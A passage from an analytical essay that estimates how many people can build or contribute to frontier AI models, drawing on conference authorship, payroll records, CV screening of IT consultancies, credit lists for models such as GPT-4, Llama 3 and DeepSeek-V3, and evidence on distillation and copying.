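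Counting one conference in one year also lowers the total, because it misses researchers who published at a rival conference or had bad luck with reviewers that year.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence that conference papers are still a useful signal. In data on 150,000 computer scientists, publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university job. So the people who publish at these conferences include many whom frontier companies want. But researchers tend to publish less once they join a company, so a tracker based on papers is better at spotting future contributors than at following current ones.

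One can combine the two main errors in a formula:

people in a tier = authors × share of authors who belong to the tier ÷ share of the tier who are authors

Suppose a conference has 20,000 authors and 5% of them, or 1,000 people, belong to the contributor tier. If a quarter of all contributors published there, the tier has 4,000 members. If instead 2% of the authors belong to the tier and half of all contributors published there, it has 800. Neither MacroPolo nor Element AI measured these two shares, and without them a count of authors is compatible with a very wide range of tier sizes.

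### Where the authors come from and where they work

Publication data are much better at showing where researchers are than how many there are. Missing half of them changes each country's percentage little if the missing half are spread across countries like the rest. The table gives the main results from the three NeurIPS conferences. "Began in" refers to the country of the first degree and "work in" to the home country of the employer or university.

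| Conference | Papers accepted | Began in China | Began in the US | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2025 | About 5,300 | 51% | 12% | 37% | 32% |

The workplace figures for 2019 and 2022 are from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), an update by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan also co-wrote the original tracker. The 18% is from WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, and the last row is from The Economist.

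China's share of authors by origin rose by 22 points in six years, far more than sampling error could explain. Its five-point lead over the United States in 2025 as a place where authors work is less certain, because the margin of error is somewhere between about 2.6 and 6.6 points. The margin would be 2.6 points if the 4,000 authors were independent draws, and 6.6 if everyone on a paper always worked in the same country, which would make the sample equivalent to about 600 draws.

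The two countries' combined share of workplaces has hardly changed: it was 70% in 2019 and 2022, and 69% in 2025. By this measure the field is about as concentrated as it was before ChatGPT, but the two countries now have similar shares, whereas one used to have most of the researchers.

A country's share can fall while its number of researchers grows, because the conference accepted about 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If papers divide between countries roughly as authors do, American institutions went from the equivalent of about 840 papers to about 1,700, and Chinese institutions from about 160 to nearly 2,000.

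The Economist gives two reasons why counts based on NeurIPS papers may overstate China's position. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies release more of their work openly, whereas leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. Both would make the American share look too small, so the actual American share of people able to build frontier models is probably higher than 32%.

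About 35% of authors at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese institution, and company staff lists give a rough check on that figure. Among 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, 15% had any degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff. On a leaked list for Meta's superintelligence laboratory, half of the researchers were listed as being from China. These two companies differ so much that a national average isn't much help in predicting the makeup of any one company's staff.

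China's rise started later among oral-paper authors. All ten Chinese-born authors in the 2018 group worked at American institutions or were about to join one. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024) reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up about a tenth of this elite in 2019 and 26% in 2022, just behind Americans at 28%. The United States was still the leading place for them to work.

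Authors are more scattered across institutions than across countries. In The Economist's sample, only 4% of authors took their first degree at Tsinghua, the most common university, and 1% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the most common American one. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, examined the affiliations on every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. They also found that many leading authors now combine a university post with a job at a major AI laboratory, which makes it harder to say where an author works than it was in 2019.

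### Who moves and who stays

The share of authors in the tracker who worked outside the country of their first degree fell from 53% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. Most people seem to settle where they attend graduate school. In the 2022 data, 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who went in China stayed there.

Immigration policy can therefore move a good deal of talent. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) calculated that if the United States expelled every researcher who had come from China and all of them went back, the country would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

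Chinese researchers have become less likely to leave China. The Economist found that roughly a third of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were working or studying in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. The share of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree who had returned to China also rose, from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

Sheehan and Zhuang reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Of the 675 authors from 2019, 100 were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten include some very influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI in China. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the best released openly.

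The two results are closer than they seem. Carnegie's 100 people were all in the United States in 2019, so the group excludes anyone who had already gone home. If 12% had returned by 2019 and a tenth of the rest returned over the next six years, about 21% of that generation would have returned by 2025, compared with 28% in The Economist's sample. Younger researchers may account for much of the remaining difference, since they face more trouble with American visas and better jobs are available to them in China.

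Some of it may also come from differences in who still publishes. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked at American companies by 2025 and 40 were professors. Sheehan and Zhuang could follow all of them, but a sample of NeurIPS 2025 authors would miss anyone who had stopped publishing after joining a company. Five of the ten who went to China became university professors, who have strong reasons to keep publishing. The Economist's 28% is therefore probably a little too high.

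## Counts drawn from employment records and CVs

Counts of authors miss people after they join a company and stop publishing. Payroll records still include them, because employers have to report wages whether or not an employee writes papers. CVs posted online also cover people who have never published. Economists have used payroll records to follow American AI researchers for two decades, and a smaller team has searched CVs for people in the consulting industry who could do machine-learning research.

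### Payroll records for 42,000 researchers

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked Microsoft Academic Graph, a large open catalogue of academic papers, to confidential wage records at the US Census Bureau. The records, which states collect for unemployment insurance, cover more than 95% of private-sector jobs.

Linking the two was difficult because a paper lists its author's name and institution but no date of birth or home address. For each author, the team looked for people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so the team kept the one who had earned wages from that institution within two years of publication. It matched 63% of author-paper pairs this way, and at least one author on 81% of papers.

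A person counted as an AI researcher if the field they had published in most was one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision and data science, even if they had published only one paper. The total of 42,000 covers everyone who appeared at any time between 2001 and 2021. Around 2020 the data contained about 34,000 people, with 22,500 in industry and 12,000 in academia (a few hundred counted in both). Twenty years earlier there were 3,500 in industry and 3,800 in academia.

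The count of 34,000 researchers in one country exceeds the 22,400 whom Element AI found worldwide at the top conferences of 2018, mainly because its definition is looser. It includes specialists in mathematical optimisation who may never have trained a neural network. "Industry" here means any employer other than a college or university, and researchers over 45 who left academia often went into health care. The data end before ChatGPT appeared, so they are more useful for showing how the workforce was changing than for estimating the size of any of the three tiers today.

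### Moves to large companies

The share of these researchers working in industry grew from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The proportion of academics leaving each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

Academics under 40 became more likely to move to large incumbents (firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees) after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The yearly rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moving to all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that transformers favoured companies with plenty of data and compute because the architecture improves reliably with more of both.

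The age cut-off may account for some of the change. Google turned 20 in 2018, so its recruits may have begun to count as joining an incumbent around then, depending on how the Census Bureau dates companies. Meta and OpenAI were too young to qualify at any point in the data. The trend towards incumbents is therefore an imperfect measure of movement to frontier laboratories.

Pay for AI researchers rose fastest at the top. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the academic threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between the two grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap among scientists in general grew by 75%. At the threshold for the top 10%, the gap for AI researchers in 2021 was only about $330,000.

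These figures leave out unexercised share options, so the true gap is probably wider. But because small differences in skill can produce very large differences in pay, the premium is weak evidence that the people who earn it are hard to replace.

### From papers to patents

Akcigit and colleagues also measured how researchers' output changes after they leave a university. They compared leavers with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year, rather than with everyone who stayed, because people who change jobs may differ from people who don't. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before they moved.

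Three years after the move, the leavers wrote 65% fewer papers and received 530% more patents than expected from the comparison group. They also earned 63% more. The patent increase is large in percentage terms because the leavers averaged only 0.06 patents a year before moving, compared with 2.09 papers. Applying the percentages to those averages gives about 0.7 papers and 0.4 patents a year, a loss of more than one paper and a gain of about a third of a patent.

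The share who published anything in a given year also fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%. If only about a third of former academics in industry publish in a given year, the share with a paper at any one conference must be smaller. This helps estimate the share of a tier who are authors, one of the unknowns in the conference counts, and suggests that a single year of NeurIPS papers misses most contributors in industry. It also explains how industry's share of AI researchers could rise by 20 points while its share of AI papers rose by only five, from 27% to 32%.

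### Searching the consultancies

Counts from payroll records still include only people who have published at least once. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, started from CVs instead. They wanted to know whether IT consultancies employ people who could be hired for AI safety research, which is short of staff. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning services. According to LinkedIn, these firms had 3,269,000 employees, including 640,000 at Tata Consultancy Services.

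The team looked for people who could write and train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, implement a method from its description, work out why a training run had gone wrong, and follow new research. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so these skills roughly match the replicator tier, though some of these people could presumably work as contributors.

The team used six methods to judge CVs. Three were keyword searches that counted terms like "research scientist" in a person's favour and terms like "customer" against them. The other three used language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to assess whether the person could design a complex model from scratch. The team instructed the language models to reject people who mainly used ready-made models, kept machine-learning systems running, or programmed chips without designing models. Frontier laboratories badly need some of those people, such as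 the engineers who rescued the K2-Horizon training run, so the search was bound to miss part of the contributor tier.

To check the method, two reviewers rated 585 CVs by hand and judged 153 of the people qualified. Combining the six verdicts identified 79% of the qualified people (sensitivity 0.79) and ruled out 92.6% of the others (specificity 0.926). No single search or language model was as accurate. The method may do somewhat worse on new CVs, because the team had picked its keywords using 421 of the same 585.

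A statistical model then turned the six verdicts on each employee into a probability that the employee was qualified, allowing for the possibility that several judges may make the same mistake about a CV. The model also used a prior, which is the share of employees assumed to be qualified before anyone looks at their CVs. The average prior was 10% for firms with fewer than 100 employees, 5% for those with up to 1,000, 1% for those with up to 10,000, and 0.1% for larger firms.

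The language models read only about 250,000 profiles. For most of the biggest firms, the team had only the total number of keyword matches, so it generated artificial employee records to fit those totals. It then halved these estimates, based on a comparison at firms where it had both profiles and keyword totals.

The central estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

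| Employees at the firm | Firms | Estimated researchers | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 284 | 166 | 28 to 420 |
| 100 to 999 | 76 | 398 | 134 to 823 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 23 | 154 | 32 to 446 |
| 10,000 or more | 20 | 401 | 57 to 1,474 |

Some of the pool that Schons and colleagues call "dormant" already worked at companies that train their own language models. Their list of consultancies includes three such companies, Cohere, Mistral AI and Yandex, which account for about 132 of the 1,121.

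### Screening for a rare skill

A test that is right about nine times in ten can still be nearly useless for finding rare people. Suppose that the 403 firms really do employ 1,121 qualified researchers, and that someone runs the combined test once over every employee and writes down the name of everyone who passes. Schons and colleagues didn't do this, but their error rates show what would happen:

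correct names = 1,121 × 0.79 ≈ 890

wrong names = (3,269,000 − 1,121) × (1 − 0.926) ≈ 242,000

At the consultancies, only about one in 270 of the people the test accepts would be qualified, compared with about four in five on the hand-rated CVs. The same test gives different results because more than a quarter of the hand-rated CVs belonged to qualified people, but only about one in 2,900 people at the consultancies was qualified.

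The specificity would have to be about 99.97% for the wrong names to fall to 890 as well. The hand-rated sample contained 432 unqualified people, which is far too few to establish that. Even a test that misclassified none of them could have a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, which would put about 23,000 wrong names on the list.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave about 700 correct names and 18,000 wrong ones. But if both tests rely on the same CVs, someone who passes the first by exaggerating their experience will probably pass the second too.

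Schons and colleagues used the priors to deal with this problem. They assumed that qualified people are very rare at a firm with 500,000 employees, so a promising CV there adds much less to the total than the same CV at a firm with 50. The drawback is that the total depends heavily on this assumption and can be badly wrong, as the method's results for AI companies show.

### Nine researchers at Anthropic

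As a further check, the team applied its method to organisations known for AI research.

| Organisation | Staff on LinkedIn | CVs that Claude accepted | Final estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 1,285 | 237 | 166 to 414 |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 397 | 96 | 61 to 173 |
| Hugging Face | 603 | 67 | 46 | 27 to 80 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | Not read | 9 | 1 to 26 |
| Mila | 872 | Not read | 0 | 0 to 0 |

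The estimates of nine researchers at Anthropic and none at Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, are obviously wrong. Schons and colleagues call such results implausibly low and give two reasons for them. The language models had not processed these organisations' CVs, so the estimates relied on keyword totals alone. The priors also came from consultancies, where skilled researchers are much rarer than at a frontier laboratory.

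The arithmetic supports them in Anthropic's case. The prior for a firm with 2,000 employees was 1%, or 20 people, and halving that gives ten. The method therefore returned almost exactly the number it would have given without any data on Anthropic's staff.

But the lack of CV readings can't be the whole explanation. The language models read the OpenAI profiles, and the final estimate was still only 96, a quarter of the number Claude accepted on its own. Even allowing for non-technical staff among the 483 people credited on GPT-5, it is hard to believe that only 96 people at the company could train a GPT-2. The 1% prior probably lowered that estimate as well.

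The method correctly found almost nobody at companies like Patagonia and Crocs, but this is only weakly reassuring because the team had set the prior for those companies at 0.01%. I would treat 1,121 as only a rough figure. Consultancies with an unusually high share of researchers probably have more of them than the estimates suggest.

### A three-day work trial

CVs are a poor guide to what people can do, so the team also gave some firms a paid test. It approached 97 companies, 57 of them from outside the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each firm had two people work on the task full time for three days. They had to extend an existing research codebase with a method for making a language model forget selected information. Two machine-learning researchers scored the results, mostly on whether the method worked and whether someone else could reproduce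 the experiments.

Three of the eight firms scored above 90% and received a recommendation, and two scored between 50% and 70% and received a conditional one. AI agents built on models from mid-2025 all failed the same task.

With only eight firms, the underlying pass rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The firms had also volunteered, got through an application process and presumably sent their best people. The trial is good evidence that some consultancies have at least two people who can do this work, but it can't show how many more there are.

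Even the highly competent firms wanted an outside researcher to set the goals and direct the research. This fits the distinction between contributors and leads, and it suggests that consultancies could add contributors more easily than leads.

### New graduates

Universities add to the pool every year. In January 2025 the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, tried to measure how fast. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they also awarded 1,484 in computer science, and many of those graduates could work on AI. CEA therefore reviewed 2,320 fields of study for its *AI Talent Report* and judged 154 relevant to AI software or hardware. It judged generously, counting computer game programming, for example, as directly relevant to AI software.

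Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, applies the same classification to 2024. American universities awarded 120,950 bachelor's degrees, 94,920 master's degrees and 6,030 doctorates in the software fields that year. The report also counts new PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who had specialised in AI. It found 442 with known jobs, about 7% of the broader doctorate count, and 288 of them worked in industry.

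In the newest figures, from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 109 North American departments and similar units awarded 2,198 doctorates in computing in 2024–25. AI and machine learning made up the largest specialty. The true total is higher because not every department replies. The survey's average response rate among American institutions is 73%, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). If the departments that didn't reply were similar to the rest, the total would be about 3,000.

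The supply of new doctoral graduates may fall around the end of the decade, when students who are now starting their doctorates will finish. Among departments that replied in both years, the number of doctorates awarded rose by 14.4% from 2024 to 2025, but the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8%. Supply also depends heavily on immigration policy, since non-residents earned 55% of the doctorates in AI software fields in 2024. For now, most graduates stay in the country. About 93% of new US doctoral graduates whose location the Computing Research Association knew took their first job in the United States.

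CEA found that demand for AI software skills had grown faster than supply. From 2015 to 2022, job postings that asked for these skills grew by 31.7% a year, while doctorates in the software fields grew by 2.9%. But most of those jobs have little to do with frontier models, and workers can move in from other fields.

David Luan estimates that about 650 people could lead or greatly help a frontier effort. In 2024, 288 people with new AI PhDs entered industry, which is almost half that number, and three years at that rate would exceed it. If his estimate is right, a shortage of AI PhDs can't explain why the group is so small. CEA also points out that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school, so a PhD isn't essential.

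### Concentration by employer

None of these sources gives the top-five share of the contributor tier, which would require a list of contributors and their employers. Akcigit and colleagues group employers by age, size and industry without naming them. The estimates for the consultancies allow us to calculate the top-five share for that part of the replicator tier. The five firms with the most researchers are Tata Consultancy Services, Accenture, Yandex, Deloitte and Cohere, which ties with Scale AI for fifth. Together the five have about 322 of the 1,121 researchers, or 29%.

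Model releases are more concentrated. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025, based on Epoch AI's list of models that were technically advanced, widely cited or historically important. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five, so the top five companies released 57% of the total. Universities produced one model without a company's help.

Counting model releases is an imperfect way to estimate staff numbers, because one team can produce several models in a year while another spends the whole year on one. Large technology companies also employ many researchers who don't work on their main models. The narrowest of the keyword searches matched 2,100 LinkedIn profiles at Meta, 1,600 at Amazon and 1,200 at Microsoft, but only 175 at OpenAI and 76 at Anthropic. Some of those matches must be wrong, especially at Amazon, which has 540,000 employees. But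 even if half the matches at the three older companies were wrong, those companies would have nearly ten times as many people with suitable CVs as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. People who look qualified on paper are therefore probably spread across more employers than the people who train the leading models.

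## Who has built frontier models, and how newcomers joined them

It is easier to find people who have trained a frontier model than to judge from CVs who might be able to, because many companies publish a list of names with each model. The lists vary greatly in length, and each company has its own rule for whom to include.

### The lists of names

OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 is the most detailed. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits about 280 people, grouped by task. About 70 worked on pretraining, 24 of them on tasks that included "training run babysitting". The list also covers lawyers, press officers and people who helped with pricing. Not everyone listed under pretraining is an engineer, since two of the people credited for pretraining data also appear in the legal section.

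*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, lists 34 leads for the model and 44 for the app, then several hundred core contributors, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists 236 core contributors, who worked on Meta's Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project, and about 320 other contributors, who worked on it for at least a fifth. The year before, Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) credited 68 people, 13 of them as leaders.

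Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 197 people on DeepSeek's contributor list for its V3 model. Of these, 150 worked in research and engineering, and the rest labelled data or handled business and compliance. For R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous a month later, DeepSeek marked 18 of 194 people as core contributors.

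| Model | Year | People credited | Whom the company singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 280 | 85 core contributors, 18 of them for pretraining |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 68 | 13 leaders |
| Gemini 1.0 | 2023 | Several hundred | 34 leads for the model, 44 for the app |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | About 560 | 236 core contributors, no leads |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 197 | Nobody |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 194 | 18 core contributors |

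Meta's author list grew eightfold in the year between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 was a bigger project, but the number of people at Meta who could train a model surely didn't grow that much, so a good part of the increase probably came from more generous rules for who gets listed.

We can see the effect of such a change directly at DeepSeek. Its first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors, and its second, four months later, had 156. The first paper also mentioned 53 people in business, compliance, data labelling and design who were not listed as authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. If the original 86 were all researchers and engineers, that group grew by 24%, to 107, by the second paper, while the whole list grew by 81%.

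### What the leads were leading

All 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining had a title such as lead, vice lead or manager, for areas such as throughput, hardware correctness, and uptime and stability. Someone who can keep thousands of chips running is essential to a training run but may not know which data to use. Only seven people on the full list of GPT-4 contributors had "overall" in their titles: one for pretraining, two for reinforcement learning and alignment, and four for the part of the model that handles images. OpenAI didn't name a lead for GPT-4 as a whole.

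Google's 34 leads also had one area each. Text had two co-leads and operations had five. Most of these people were probably very good at their own area, but that doesn't mean they could have directed the whole effort. A list of area leads will therefore overstate the size of the lead tier.

If ten companies each had a team of this kind, counting only people with an overall title, as on OpenAI's list, would give 70 leads. Counting everyone Google called a lead for the model would give 340, and counting every researcher and engineer, as on DeepSeek's list for V3, would give 1,500. David Luan estimates that fewer than 150 people could direct an effort, and that the total is about 650 with other valuable contributors included. Both estimates fall within the range of these counts, but so would figures half or twice as large.

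Some credit lists make leaders hard to identify. The 236 core contributors to Llama 3 include all 13 leaders of Llama 2, but the list is alphabetical and doesn't distinguish them from the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists Liang Wenfeng, who runs the company, between two other names beginning with "Wen". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, has no lead title in the GPT-4 credits and appears under "additional contributions" with Sam Altman and a few others.

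The lists also leave out much of the support that a model needs. OpenAI thanked the rest of its staff, and thanked Microsoft for designing and managing the computing infrastructure, but didn't name the Microsoft engineers involved. Meta thanked more than a hundred other people for helping with Llama 3. DeepSeek, unusually, named its data labellers, about one for every five researchers and engineers. OpenAI named the managers of its human-written data but apparently not the people who wrote it. A new company that hired everyone on the GPT-4 list would still need to find a substitute for all this support.

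### DeepSeek's team

DeepSeek started in 2023 and had a model near the frontier by the end of 2024, so its staff are good evidence of how much experience a new team needs. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They found 211 of them, of whom 201 had a known employer or university.

Of those 201 people, 111 had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Google appears once in the list of American institutions, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear at all. OpenAlex would miss a job that led to no publications, but its records would probably show some sign of a large group of former OpenAI staff. DeepSeek therefore seems to have got close to the leading American companies without hiring many people from them.

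The data on individuals are less reliable. The same list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. A few people may have moved from medicine to language models, but more likely OpenAlex sometimes merged the records of different people with the same name, which happens easily when Chinese names are written in the Latin alphabet. Merged records have extra employers and citations, so the true share of DeepSeek authors with entirely Chinese careers is probably higher than 55%.

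The same problem weakens another of the study's conclusions, that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all". Their median number of citations was 249, not far below the median of 338 for o1's 265 authors at OpenAI. The averages were much further apart, at 1,059 and 4,403, because OpenAI had a few extremely well-cited people. If merged records inflated the Chinese figures more than the American ones, DeepSeek's team was less experienced than these figures suggest, which would make its success better evidence that newcomers can learn the work.

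Zegart and Johnston also identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who had worked on all five papers. Of the 28 with known affiliations, half had spent time outside China. Thirty-one is a plausible size for the group that carried DeepSeek's know-how from one model to the next, though some of these people may have done the same specialised job each time.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven DeepSeek papers. The number of authors had risen to 356, and 53.5% of those with known affiliations had entirely Chinese careers. The Key Team still had 31 members. It includes only people who worked on every paper, so it can shrink as DeepSeek publishes more but can never grow. We therefore can't infer from its steady size how many newer employees could now lead a project.

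It does suggest that DeepSeek keeps crediting people after they leave. If the number is still 31, these should be the same 31 people, unless the researchers changed how they matched names. One is Luo Fuli, whom DeepSeek had already marked as departed, along with nine others, in its V3 report of December 2024. A count of DeepSeek's authors therefore includes some people who now work for its competitors.

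冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, reports where several of them went. Luo became head of Xiaomi's AI laboratory in November 2025. Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent's language-model team at the end of that year, Ruan Chong became chief scientist of a self-driving company in January 2026, and Guo Daya joined ByteDance in April as one of the leads of its work on agents. All four belonged to the Key Team and were contributors without leadership titles at DeepSeek, but other companies gave at least three of them senior positions. So some people in the lead tier may not be listed as leads anywhere until they change employers.

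DeepSeek has few titles because it has hardly any hierarchy. According to 冯, the research team has only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and can quickly give compute to a young researcher with a good idea. Liang discourages overtime because he thinks tired people make poor decisions and waste compute. At a meeting in the first half of 2026, he told investors that keeping the team stable was a core interest he could not compromise on. He was raising money at the time and had reasons to discourage investors from poaching his staff, but the remark also suggests he doesn't think he could easily replace them.

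DeepSeek still had only a few hundred employees in November 2026, although it had been trying to grow. Hale (2026), in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, reported in June that it wanted to at least double the size of every department. In September it advertised about 150 positions, all in engineering and none in research, according to Tao (2026) in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*. The new engineers would run the company's online services and build the computing systems that its agents and researchers use. Cui Tianyi, who leads one of the teams, explained that everything in computing becomes far more complex as it grows. A few dozen researchers may be enough to find a good method, but a company needs many more people to train and serve models at scale.

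### Companies founded by people who left

Other new laboratories began with people who had worked on frontier models before. In a set of AI-written forecasts, FutureSearch could confirm only about 20 employees across six such companies who had held senior positions at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Thinking Machines Lab had between five and nine, and Safe Superintelligence had two. Discovery Loop had four, all founders, including Jeff Dean, long one of Google's best-known engineers. These are minimums because they count only people whose former titles are public.

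Reflection AI, with about 320 employees, is similar in size to DeepSeek. FutureSearch could confirm only a small senior group there with experience building frontier models, including the co-founders Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly at DeepMind. Even if the true number is ten, more than 300 employees joined without that experience. Such a company can train its own contributors, much as Luan described newcomers learning quickly beside a few experienced colleagues. DeepSeek's case suggests that a team can manage without any experienced colleagues, at least if it has enough compute and time for its own experiments.

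Several founders are on the lists of names already mentioned. Antonoglou was a co-lead for reinforcement-learning techniques on Gemini, and David Silver, who now runs Ineffable Intelligence, was a co-lead for fine-tuning. Daniel Levy, one of GPT-4's four overall leads for vision, became president of Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, GPT-4's overall lead for reinforcement learning and alignment, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Adding up every company's leads would therefore count some people twice. When a new laboratory opens, it spreads the existing leads across more employers, which makes the lead tier less concentrated but no larger. The tier grows later, when the old employer promotes replacements and the new one trains its recruits.

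FutureSearch expected non-compete clauses and garden leave (paid notice during which a person may not work for a rival) to delay many moves to rivals by six to twelve months. Some secrets last only about that long, as the quick copying of o1 showed, so a researcher who has to wait a year may arrive with skills but few secrets.

### Whether most engineers lack only compute and intent

DeepSeek's success fits a broader argument that the know-how for building powerful AI isn't scarce. AI methods tend to be simple once someone has found them, news of them travels quickly, and intelligent engineers live all over the world. On this view, most of these engineers are behind the frontier because they lack the money for compute or have never tried to build such a system. Both obstacles should shrink as computing gets cheaper and the rewards become more obvious.

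The argument requires only that competent people can see roughly which methods to try, not that anyone already knows how to build AGI. For example, today's systems have trouble staying on course through very long tasks. Possible remedies include having the model summarise its earlier work, letting it store notes and look them up, training it on longer tasks, dividing a plan among copies of the model, and periodically updating its parameters with its experience. Some combination of these may well work, and finding the right one would take experiments. Once one company has succeeded, others know that it can be done and can narrow their own search.

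People changing jobs account for only a small part of how capability spreads. Stolen or deliberately released models, and training on a rival's outputs, probably spread it faster than any individual who moves. If so, the number of people in the lead tier today is a poor guide to how many groups will have a given capability in a few years.

A follower can need much less compute than the leader, which gives this some support. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which came first. Epoch has also heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if it is true, Anthropic already had excellent researchers and plenty of chips, so it is better evidence of how fast ideas spread between leading companies than of what an ordinary engineer could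 do.

Copying is also often imperfect. The academics who reconstructed AlphaFold 2 knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Their model scored about 80% on a standard measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. They may also have used about half as much compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from missing know-how.

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI examined whether companies could make up for having a tenth of their rivals' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Companies with so much less compute might develop better methods, copy methods from others, or learn from rivals' models.

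A shortage of compute pushes researchers towards efficient ideas, and DeepSeek's researchers have produced several. A company with smaller training runs can also try riskier designs, because it loses less if a run fails. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some ideas save more compute the larger the model is, so they most help companies that can train the largest models. Epoch AI notes that the transformer, the modern language models built on it, and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

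Large companies also copy from the open literature, and DeepSeek's published methods are as useful to OpenAI as to a start-up. Even a follower who understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train one like it, while the leader kept working. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and they could skip many of those experiments if other companies' know-how were freely available.

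### Learning from another company's model

Companies can get around missing know-how by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than pretraining uses. On problems from a high-school mathematics competition, R1 got 79.8% right, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion got 28.9%.

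Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

Epoch AI thinks that distillation can probably reduce the compute a company needs several times over, though the evidence is patchy. The effect on a shortage is easy to work out:

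remaining shortage = original shortage ÷ saving from distillation

If the company had a tenth of what it needed, a fourfold saving would still leave it needing 2.5 times what it had. The size of the saving depends heavily on what one measures, and distilled models often do better on popular tests than in general use. A leading company can limit the saving by keeping its best model private.

Distillation complicates a count of skilled people because a team can use it to build a good model without being able to invent one. A replicator with access to R1's outputs could produce a model that solves most of those competition problems without knowing how to make a model reason from scratch. Some companies with impressive models may therefore have fewer people in the lead tier than their results suggest. But distillation doesn't completely replace skill. Nathan Lambert points out that training a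 model to reason across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so the team still has to build and run the systems for that training.

### What the lag can tell us

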